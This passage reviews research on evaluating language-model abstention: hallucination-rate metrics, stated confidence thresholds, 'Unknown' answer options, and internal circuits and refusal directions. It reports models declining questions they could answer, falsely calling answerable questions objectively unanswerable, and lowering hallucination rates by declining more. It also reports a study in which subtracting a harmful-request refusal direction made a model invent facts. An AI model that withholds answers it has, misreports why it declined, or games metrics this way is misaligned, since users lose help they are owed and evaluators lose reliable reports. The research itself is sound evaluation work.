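This is the rule with L = 1, scaled to run from −100 to 100. Kalai and colleagues think its 50% threshold doesn't suit every use but is arguably better than a threshold of zero.

A partially correct answer scores 0, the same as declining to answer. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct and scores 0, while "28.0" loses a point. A model that is unsure of the exact figure can therefore avoid losing a point by rounding, which is a mild form of hedging.

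Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 they tested. They add that no model came close to doing this, since the lowest share of questions attempted was 42% and the next lowest was 65%.

Researchers disagree about whether every test should work this way. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks themselves to give credit for admitting uncertainty. Artificial Analysis (2025) distinguishes factual recall, where a model should never make things up, from tasks such as coding a new feature, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. This distinction seems reasonable when the user can run the code and see whether it works, but it is weaker when a faulty program looks finished and nobody checks it.

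Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

i / (p + i + a).

The rate is the share of the questions the model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none. OpenAI's website uses the term for the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. By that definition, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a rate of 26% on SimpleQA. By Artificial Analysis's definition, that 26% would be divided by the 78% of questions the model did not get right, giving a rate of 33%.

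A model can bring this rate down by declining more, without getting any better at telling what it knows. Suppose a weak model would get 20 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it starts declining questions at random:

| Answered | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 100% | 20% | −60 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 44% | 10% | −30 |
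| 10 | 2 | 8 | 8% | 2% | −6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The hallucination rate falls from 100% to 8% although the answers that remain are as unreliable as before. The index doesn't expose this either. It rises, because a model that is right less than half the time gains from any kind of silence. (For a model with 80% accuracy, declining half the questions at random would cut the hallucination rate from 100% to 17% but also halve the index, from 60 to 30.)

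It does show up in accuracy, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of all questions answered correctly, and which falls from 20% to 2%. A model that knows little and declines sensibly could also have low accuracy, so it helps to combine accuracy with the hallucination rate. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share answered wrongly. In the third row, the model answers 8% of all questions wrongly and 2% correctly, so it is still right on only a fifth of the questions it answers.

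In the results that Jackson and colleagues published, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. They class Haiku among the models with "higher reliability", but its accuracy was only 16%, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Leaving partial answers aside, Haiku was right on about 42% of the questions it answered, and GPT-5 on about 44%. Haiku gave far fewer right and wrong answers, but a user who got a definite answer from either model had about the same reason to trust it.

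In a later version of the standings, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model could get a rate that low by reliably declining the questions it would get wrong, or by declining almost every question.

### Standings in late 2026

Leading models have improved a great deal since the first results, when only three scored above zero and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, has a new set of 3,000 questions with the easiest ones removed, so its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. It also renames the index the Net Score. The top three on each measure were:

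| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max setting), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (next setting down), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Under these definitions, Gemini 4 Carbon's Net Score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Claude leads 68 to 59 with no penalty, but Gemini leads at L = 1. At L = 3, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2. As with the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, which model ranks higher depends on the penalty, though both models here clearly beat the always-abstain baseline at L = 1.

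Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not in the top three on Net Score. Its score is therefore at most 46, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. It must have declined, or only partly answered, nearly all the others. This could reflect excellent judgement about hard questions or excessive caution. Evaluators can't tell which from the published figures, but they could find out by forcing the model to answer the questions it declined.

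Such comparisons are easier when evaluators publish the share of questions attempted. Artificial Analysis (2026) did so in September, on the older question set, reporting that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. The index stayed level because the share of questions answered wrongly, calculated from these rates, rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%, cancelling the 1.8-point gain in right answers.

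The hallucination rate also affects a model's general ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for its hallucination rate. A model that answered every question and got half right would also get 5 points, all for accuracy.

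This formula can even penalize correct answers. A model might get 70 of 100 questions right, get 24 wrong and decline 6. Its hallucination rate is then 24 out of 30, or 80%, so it earns 7 points for accuracy and 1 for not hallucinating. If it also answers the other 6 correctly, it earns 7.6 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate becomes 24 out of 24, so it earns nothing for not hallucinating. Its total drops from 8 to 7.6, even though it gave no more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1's figures are near the point at which replacing an abstention with a right answer stops raising the total. The Net Score doesn't have this fault and would rise from 46 to 52 in the same example.

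## Stating the penalty in the question: whether models decline according to the stakes

When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, most of the four leading models they tested declined to answer more often as the confidence threshold rose. The models may have been comparing their chance of being right with the threshold, or the stricter wording may have made them more cautious in general. To find out, an evaluator can ask the same questions at several thresholds and track the responses to each question separately.

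The scoring rule doesn't change what a model knows, so raising the threshold t should never make the model decline fewer questions overall. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one, a requirement known as monotonicity. A model that follows the threshold will meet both requirements, but meeting them doesn't prove that a model follows it, because a model that declines everything also meets them.

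### One line of wording against the stated threshold

Moon ran this test on 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and come from four openly published families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each family, Moon tested a version trained on example replies, a version that had also been through preference training, and the released model. The 1,000 short-answer questions came equally from two question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

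The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t and explains that abstaining earns t points. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of those 500 questions that each model declined. The last three models are larger, and Moon tested them separately.

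| Model | Rule alone, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Rule and added line, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

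At t = 0.75, the added line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, which is the wrong direction. Even when the prompt stated no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

Lack of room to decline more probably doesn't fully explain the flat results on the right of the table, where the model already declines 93% of questions. Abstention didn't rise without the line either, though the model had plenty of room there. It also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line.

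Other wording changes also mattered more than the threshold. At t = 0.75, the abstention rate was 24% when the prompt expressed the rule as points lost for errors, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. The rate was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold but invited the model to say "I don't know". It was only 9% when the prompt asked for a reply of a few words, so the effect of the "I abstain" line probably doesn't come from asking for a short reply.

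Moon then tested all 1,000 questions, without the added line, at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 to check monotonicity, meaning that a model that declines a question at one threshold also declines it at every higher one. On average, a checkpoint violated this on 13.5% of the questions. The share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1%, and the released OLMo 3 had the highest. The OLMo 2 checkpoints had the lowest shares, but they declined at most 5% of questions at t = 0.75, so they had few chances to reverse a decision.

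A fixed belief about a question cannot produce such a reversal. Moon allows that stating a different threshold might change the model's belief, or that its decisions might be unstable for other reasons. Either way, a user who raised the threshold to make the model more cautious would sometimes get an answer that the model had withheld at a lower one.

With the "I abstain" line, reversals affected at most 7.6% of questions in any checkpoint. The decisions were therefore largely consistent with a model that estimates its chance of being right at below one half on nearly every question. The released OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5, and it got 32% of those right when told never to abstain. Declining so often therefore wasn't unreasonable overall, but it withheld about 155 correct answers.

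### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. For 50 questions, the prompt contained the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability (from 20% to 95%) that this answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain.

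A model that follows the rule and states an 80% probability that its answer is correct would answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. Moon scored models so that one following the rule perfectly gets 1 and one ignoring the threshold gets 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The released OLMo 3 was among the more responsive. The stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain rose from 55% to 68% as t went from 0.5 to 0.9. For Tulu 3, this point stayed below 20% and fell as t rose.

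The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models weighted their own judgement of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, so Moon's figure didn't fully replace their estimate. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. These models could partly apply the rule to numbers alone but hardly did so when the prompt included a real answer.

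### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the threshold, an operator can apply it instead. Moon first told the model to answer every question. Moon then asked it, in a new conversation, whether each answer was correct, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Moon used questions with known answers to convert this probability into an estimated chance of being right, without changing how the answers ranked. The system released an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold t, so raising t could never increase the number of answers released.

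The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, with results averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The last two columns give the points gained per 100 questions relative to declining every question.

| t | Coverage: added line | Coverage: outside threshold | Accuracy: added line | Accuracy: outside threshold | Gain: added line | Gain: outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
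| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5, mostly because it produced many more answers. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 0.9 neither method did much better than declining every question.

Moon also compared the questions the two methods chose when both answered the same number. The models' forced answers were right on about 85% of the questions they had chosen to answer with the added line, compared with 47% of questions chosen at random. Choosing by the "True" score gave 87–89%, which wasn't a clear improvement. So the models chose questions on which they were reliable, but they chose about the same number whatever the threshold was.

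For these results, the scores were converted using questions from the same datasets. When Moon did the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored 6.6 points per 100 lower than it would have by declining everything. That implies only about half its answers were right. Converting on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the system too cautious, though it still gained 14.2 points at t = 0.5. In both cases the order of the answers was unaffected, but the calibration failed. An operator who can't get labelled questions resembling real use therefore can't rely on an outside threshold to reach the intended accuracy.

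Training the model to apply the threshold only partly worked. Moon trained the released OLMo 3 to answer or decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a laxer threshold not used in training. A version trained at four thresholds answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold t rose and reversed itself on just 0.1% of them. But adding one harmless sentence that asked for a reply of a few words largely removed the effect in both versions, which then answered at least 92% of questions at t = 0.75.

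### Larger penalties and rewards for declining

Moon's models were small, but larger ones have failed similar tests. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The penalty went up to 100 points, while a correct answer earned 1 point and declining earned 0. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

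The models' abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence barely changed either, as it should, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the confidence needed to justify answering rises with the penalty, from about 0.91 (10/11) at a penalty of 10 to about 0.99 at a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of GPT-5 mini's decisions to answer or abstain followed this threshold, given its own stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

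Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, withholding answers whose stated confidence fell below it. This removed many errors and improved all ten models' scores on that test, but every model still scored below the always-abstain baseline because the remaining errors had been given very high confidence. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91% although very few of its answers were right.

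Raising the reward for declining can change a model's behavior more than raising the penalty for errors. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would score 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. Under these payoffs, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 70%. Raising the penalty for errors to 100 lifts this threshold to about 99%, yet the share of questions the model declined, among those it would have got wrong, went from 48% to 47%. When the researchers instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, that share rose to 78%.

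With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer, the best strategy is to decline every question, even those the model is sure about. GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. Moon interprets this to mean that whether a prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than the size of the reward. This would also explain why raising t had so little effect in Moon's own tests, where t was the reward for abstaining.

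Zong and colleagues' full method, I-CALM, combines announced payoffs with a request for stated confidence and a short list of principles such as truthfulness and humility. Removing the request for confidence cut GPT-5 mini's coverage on PopQA from 56% to 25% and its abstention quality from 0.44 to 0.30. Removing the payoffs raised coverage to 76% but lowered abstention quality to 0.33. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answered only 0.2% of the questions when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and an evaluator who had tried only that prompt would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing. With the full method, it answered 45% of the questions and its abstention quality was 0.49.

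### Evidence that abstention follows confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in up to four phases.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option, recalibrated using another 1,000 questions. Because the models couldn't decline in this phase, the measure couldn't simply reflect a decision to decline.

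The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's general difficulty, its subject and phrasing, or how easily Wikipedia searches turned up relevant text. Confidence predicted abstention in all four models.

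But relying on its confidence to decide when to answer didn't make GPT-4o good at avoiding errors. It got 63.7% of questions right in the first phase and 69.1% of those it chose to answer in the second. If its answers stayed much the same between phases, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. They first recorded this activity on 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction, then added it to the model's activity or subtracted it while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28% of these questions without the intervention, 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

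The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure partly restates the outcome, because Gemma abstained whenever the fifth option had the highest probability, and the measure of the confidence shift included that probability. The direction may also contain a general preference for the fifth option. The experiment establishes that internal activity linked to the choice between answering and abstaining controls abstention, but it is less clear that this activity represents only the chance of being right.

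In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. It told the model to rate its confidence silently, then answer if the rating was above the threshold and choose option 5 if it was below. In this phase, option 5 meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. Models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined.

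The models departed from the stated threshold by different amounts. A model that is 80% confident in an answer should be equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold is 80%. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that, at this confidence, DeepSeek reached that point at a threshold of about 76%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. Moon points out that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. A calibrated model would have declined none, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

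### Why the results differ

Some of these findings are compatible, because a model can decline more when it is less confident without declining more when the threshold is higher. Kumaran and colleagues mainly asked about the effect of confidence, and Moon mainly asked about the effect of the threshold. With the "I abstain" line, Moon's checkpoints roughly fit this pattern, since they answered the questions on which they were reliable, whatever the number in the prompt.

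The results conflict on whether abstention rises with the threshold. Model size may explain part of the conflict but is unlikely to explain all of it. Kumaran and colleagues' models had 27 to 671 billion parameters, and in three of the families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied a probability. But Qwen3-14B, which scored 0.46 on that test, raised its own abstention by only 3.4 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, and the two 32-billion-parameter models changed theirs by less than a point. Wang and colleagues also found almost no response in DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of the model that followed thresholds fairly closely in Kumaran and colleagues' test.

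The task probably matters as well. Kumaran and colleagues' models chose a single number from a list, with instructions that spelled out each step of the decision. When they abstained, they got help from a perfect adviser, which may be more attractive than giving no answer. Wang and colleagues' models faced much harder questions, and their prompts stated a penalty that the model had to convert into a threshold. That conversion can't explain Moon's results, because Moon's prompts stated the threshold directly.

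Kumaran and colleagues also chose conditions in which models abstained. Their original wording had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. These choices make sense for studying how abstention works, but they make models in general look more responsive than they are.

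Moon didn't test frontier models. On a version of SimpleQA, Moon's four released models scored worse than always abstaining would at t = 0.75 and 0.9, as Kalai and colleagues' leading models had, but none of the four declined detectably more at the higher threshold. The newest model in any of these studies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dates from March 2026, so the leading models of late 2026 have yet to be tested with a stated threshold.

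### What an evaluator should report

Moon recommends that when evaluators state a scoring rule, they report how often the model declines, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

The abstention rate is hard to interpret alone, since one line of wording can move it by 71 points. To measure how a model responds to the threshold, an evaluator needs to test at least two thresholds and measure both the change in coverage between them and the share of questions that the model declined at the lower threshold but answered at the higher one. The evaluator should report the abstention rate with that share, because a model that nearly always answers or nearly always declines will have few such reversals.

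Evaluators can judge a model's choice of which questions to answer by using forced answers to compare that choice with a selection of the same size made by another measure of confidence. Moon found this comparison the most fragile of the three. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints on average withheld more correct answers than the "True" score would have, but the size and sometimes the direction of this gap depended on the checkpoint and on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts.

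Evaluators should also say how they identified abstentions. Under the rule alone at t = 0.75, 12.7% of replies declined openly in the first sentence, and the grading model counted another 7.7% as abstentions because they contained no definite answer. In OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all abstentions were of the second kind, so a search for phrases such as "I don't know" would have found almost none of them. Evaluators should change only the threshold between prompts and repeat the whole test with at least one other wording.

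## Adding an "Unknown" option: models decline questions they can answer

Moon found that a line inviting models to decline changed abstention far more than the stated threshold did. An "Unknown" option also lets them decline, but without mentioning points. Removing the option should produce guesses if models choose it only when they can't work out the answer, but many correct answers if they choose it partly because it is available.

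Ling, Tang and colleagues began studying such answers in *WAKENLLM* (July 2025). The results below come from the 2026 revision, *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. Its main tests used three low-cost models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A partner company hosted the models on its own computers, and the researchers report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

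### What the extra option changed

The true/false questions came from two sets of logic problems, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem gives some facts and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the facts make the hypothesis true or false. FLD's problems are artificial and can need long chains of deduction, while FOLIO's are shorter and in ordinary English. Each model answered 500 questions from each set, half true and half false, so every question had a definite answer. The models answered first with two options and then with "Unknown" ("Uncertain" in FOLIO) as a third.

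With "Unknown" as a third option, the models declined 34.5% of the questions, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. They declined 39–69% of the FLD questions, depending on the model, and 15–22% of the FOLIO ones.

Ling and colleagues found little change when they added "Unknown" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions on school science, medicine, logic and a mixture of 57 subjects. Average accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and no model declined more than 7.4% of any set. Difficulty alone can't explain the contrast, because the models got only 51–73% of the multiple-choice logic questions right even without the extra option.

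Ling and colleagues then varied the true/false format. Labelling the three options A, B and C changed abstention by 1.7 points on average, and moving "Unknown" to another position changed it by at most 4.1 points. When they replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models still chose it about as often, with an average difference of 2.5 points and a maximum of 6.2. They conclude that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means.

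The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation. When the researchers added the third option, they also changed the instruction from "true or false" to "true, false, or undetermined", and they kept that wording when they renamed the option "Cerulean". A model that judged a hypothesis undetermined had only that option to choose. The multiple-choice instruction stayed the same and never suggested that a question might have no answer. Suggesting this to a model may therefore matter more than adding an option. Kumaran and colleagues included such a suggestion in the multiple-choice test where GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but those questions were about obscure facts, so the comparison is loose.

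In these logic problems, "Unknown" is also the correct answer when the facts neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis. The models chose it for 85.1% of such cases in a separate test. A model that chooses it for a solvable problem may be wrongly claiming that the facts don't settle the hypothesis, rather than admitting that it doesn't know the answer.

### Forcing an answer

Ling and colleagues continued each conversation in which a model had declined a question. They told the model to pay more attention, said that the question could be reasoned out, and required it to choose True or False. The models then got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% expected from blind guessing. The figure ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and question set.

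The models could therefore often give the right answer to a question they had declined. How often they "knew" it is harder to say. Suppose a model either knows an answer for certain or flips a coin, and let a be the share it knows. Then

a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.661,

which gives a ≈ 0.32. Ling and colleagues call this a lower bound on the share of abstentions that hide an available answer. But the same result would appear if the model had a 66% chance on every question and was certain of none. In that case, it should answer them all if the correctness threshold is 0.5 and decline them all if it is 0.75. The prompts stated no penalty, so a model had no way to tell which policy was wanted.

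The follow-up message may also have inflated the figure, because it gave the model a second attempt and, unlike the first prompt, stated that a definite answer existed. As a rough check, the models scored 19.8 points lower than on the original two-option test after declining 34.5% of the questions. If their other answers stayed the same, they had originally answered about 57% of the declined questions correctly, which is much closer to chance.

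Blind guessing may not be the right comparison either. The full sets were half true and half false, but the declined questions need not have been. If two-thirds of them were false, a model that always answered "False" would be right 67% of the time. One published example shows how a model could be right by defaulting to "False". Jack is either a human or a phone, and the premises imply that he is human, so he can't be an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano missed this and chose "Uncertain", reasoning that nothing proved Jack was an iPhone. When it had to choose between "True" and "False", it correctly answered "False", but a model that had only failed to find a proof would naturally do the same.

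The cases behind this average differ widely. GPT-5.4-nano declined 69.4% of the FLD questions, although it got 61.9% right without the option. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty. I think it is closer to evidence for genuine uncertainty, because the model's forced answers there were right only 52.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

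The model must have been right on roughly four in five of the questions it chose to answer for its forced and voluntary answers together to match its earlier score. The combinations where forced accuracy was well above chance are better evidence of withheld ability.

When the researchers asked each declined question three more times, the models declined all three times in 66.1% of cases (the same as the forced-answer figure, by coincidence). This consistency rules out random fluctuation, but a well-calibrated model would also keep declining the same hard questions.

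Other designs avoid some of these problems. Zong and colleagues ask for a best guess in the original prompt, so the request doesn't suggest that declining was a mistake. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each science question in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one without it, and always includes an option to abstain. An evaluator can compare how often a model declines when the correct answer is listed with how often it picks a wrong option when it isn't.

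*Second Guess* (2026) detects uncertainty by asking a model a four-option question twice, the second time with "I don't know" as an extra option, and treating any change of answer as an abstention. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that this method is safer for multiple-choice questions than for true/false ones, where the new prompt itself might cause the change.

### The models' explanations and their reasoning

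Ling and colleagues also prompted the models to give a reason for choosing "Unknown". The options were that the question was too difficult for the model or that it was objectively unanswerable. The models selected the second reason in 94.6–100% of cases, depending on the model and question set, although every question was answerable. An evaluator who relied on these explanations would discard valid questions.

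The models' self-reports didn't match their ability, but this isn't evidence that they were hiding anything. In a logic problem, "objectively unanswerable" means almost the same thing as "Unknown", so the models may have repeated their first answer. The choices also didn't include "I could have answered this".

To try to tell whether models had reached an answer before declining, the researchers checked the written reasoning with a small language model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. Across all the true/false questions, it failed to find the correct conclusion in 34.4% of the reasoning without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it. That 2.6-point increase is much smaller than the 19.8-point loss of accuracy, which could mean that models often reason correctly and then choose "Unknown" anyway.

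The declined questions don't support that interpretation well. On those questions, 40.6% of the reasoning pointed to the correct answer, 37.4% pointed to the opposite answer, and the rest pointed to neither. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this is no better than an even split. In one FLD example, GPT-5.4-nano completed a five-step proof when it had two options. With "Unknown" as a third option, it noted that no fact directly stated something the proof needed, and stopped without trying to derive it. In that case, the option seems to have changed the reasoning as well as the final answer.

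### Reading the answer layer by layer

A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next word. A *logit lens* applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers, which roughly shows what the model would write if it stopped there.

Ling and colleagues applied this to three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 readable layers. They measured how much the extra option raised the score of "Unknown" relative to the two real answers, on a logarithmic scale where each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Over the last eight layers, the average rise was 13.9 units in the version trained on example replies, 4.7 in the base model (which had no assistant training) and 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning without such examples. They conclude that training on examples causes most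 of the tendency to choose "Unknown", which then overrides the answer late in processing.

The comparison between versions is useful, but the evidence for an override is indirect. The researchers did not test whether the middle layers contained the correct answer, and they asked for a one-word reply, so the model could not reason first. The readings also differed little between declined questions and those the model got wrong even without the option, so an evaluator could not use them to find withheld answers. In the version trained on examples, the gap between these two groups was 1.0 unit at the last layer, whereas adding the option raised the reading by 11.7.

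### Training, difficulty and size

Another test used Google's Gemma models at four sizes, from about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests, raised both accuracy and unnecessary abstention. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. At the two larger sizes, tuning still improved accuracy, but the difference in abstention between base and tuned models mostly disappeared. This was partly because the larger base models declined more than the smaller ones, so increasing size did not simply eliminate unnecessary abstention.

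Ling and colleagues suggest that models decline questions they can answer because of their training examples. Training rewards the reply "Unknown" both when a question is impossible and when it is merely too hard, and the reply looks the same in both cases. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the examples.

The models also declined more FLD questions as the number of steps in the proof grew, as you would expect if they were genuinely uncertain. But abstention could exceed 20% even on problems that needed only one to three steps.

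### Locating the decision to answer or decline

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that control whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half the questions were answerable. The others had no known answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

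They first measured whether each model leaned toward answering or abstaining just before it began its reply. They took the score of the most likely first word of an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear". The sign of this margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model that affected the margin. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block that processes each word's position separately. They attached a dial to each of the most promising parts, then tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the tuning twice, once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. They classed parts whose dials stayed up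 despite the downward pressure as promoting answers, and parts whose dials stayed down despite the upward pressure as promoting abstention. Together these parts made up about 5% of a typical model, and the answer-promoting ones were generally in earlier layers.

The researchers then amplified each group. Separately, they trained a small classifier to decide whether the model should answer, based on the activity of these parts. The last figure in the table follows from the classifier's overall accuracy of 81.4%.

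| | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-promoting parts amplified threefold | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting parts amplified threefold | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Classifier reading these parts | 12.7% | about 25% |

Amplification made the models more or less likely to answer in general, so it reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The classifier reduced both, which means these parts contain information about answerability that the models don't fully use.

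Removing the answer-promoting group switched 31.7% of all test questions from abstention to an answer, and only 3.4% the other way. The group names are therefore a poor guide to what the parts do. The method classifies a part by whether it affects answerable or unanswerable questions more, so a part that always pushes towards answering can still count as abstention-promoting.

Nguyen and colleagues describe unsupported answers as a failure of control rather than knowledge. Their interventions suggest that the two are partly separate, because they changed whether the model answered without teaching it anything. But the study did not check whether the model would have answered the answerable questions correctly. Some of the 32% it declined may have been questions it would have got wrong, in which case declining them was sensible.

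### Whether evaluators could use internal readings

The classifier is wrong too often to settle individual cases. Its accuracy was 86–95% on one question set not used in its training and 73–80% on another, depending on the model. Even a perfect classifier would only identify which questions are answerable, not which ones a particular model can answer.

Internal signals for different reasons to decline can also overlap. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared a model's internal activity on pairs of questions that differed in one phrase, which made one of them ambiguous, unanswerable or harmful. They then added the average difference to the model's activity on other questions, or subtracted it. When they subtracted the difference for harmful requests in Qwen3-4B, the model no longer expressed doubt about a question on a made-up film character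 and invented an actress who had played the role.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that the two kinds of refusal share a dominant pattern and become clearly distinct only in the final layers. The overlap is only partial. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the safety pattern nearly eliminated unnecessary safety refusals, but models still declined 30–50% of requests that were unsuitable for reasons other than safety, such as being incomplete or unsupported.

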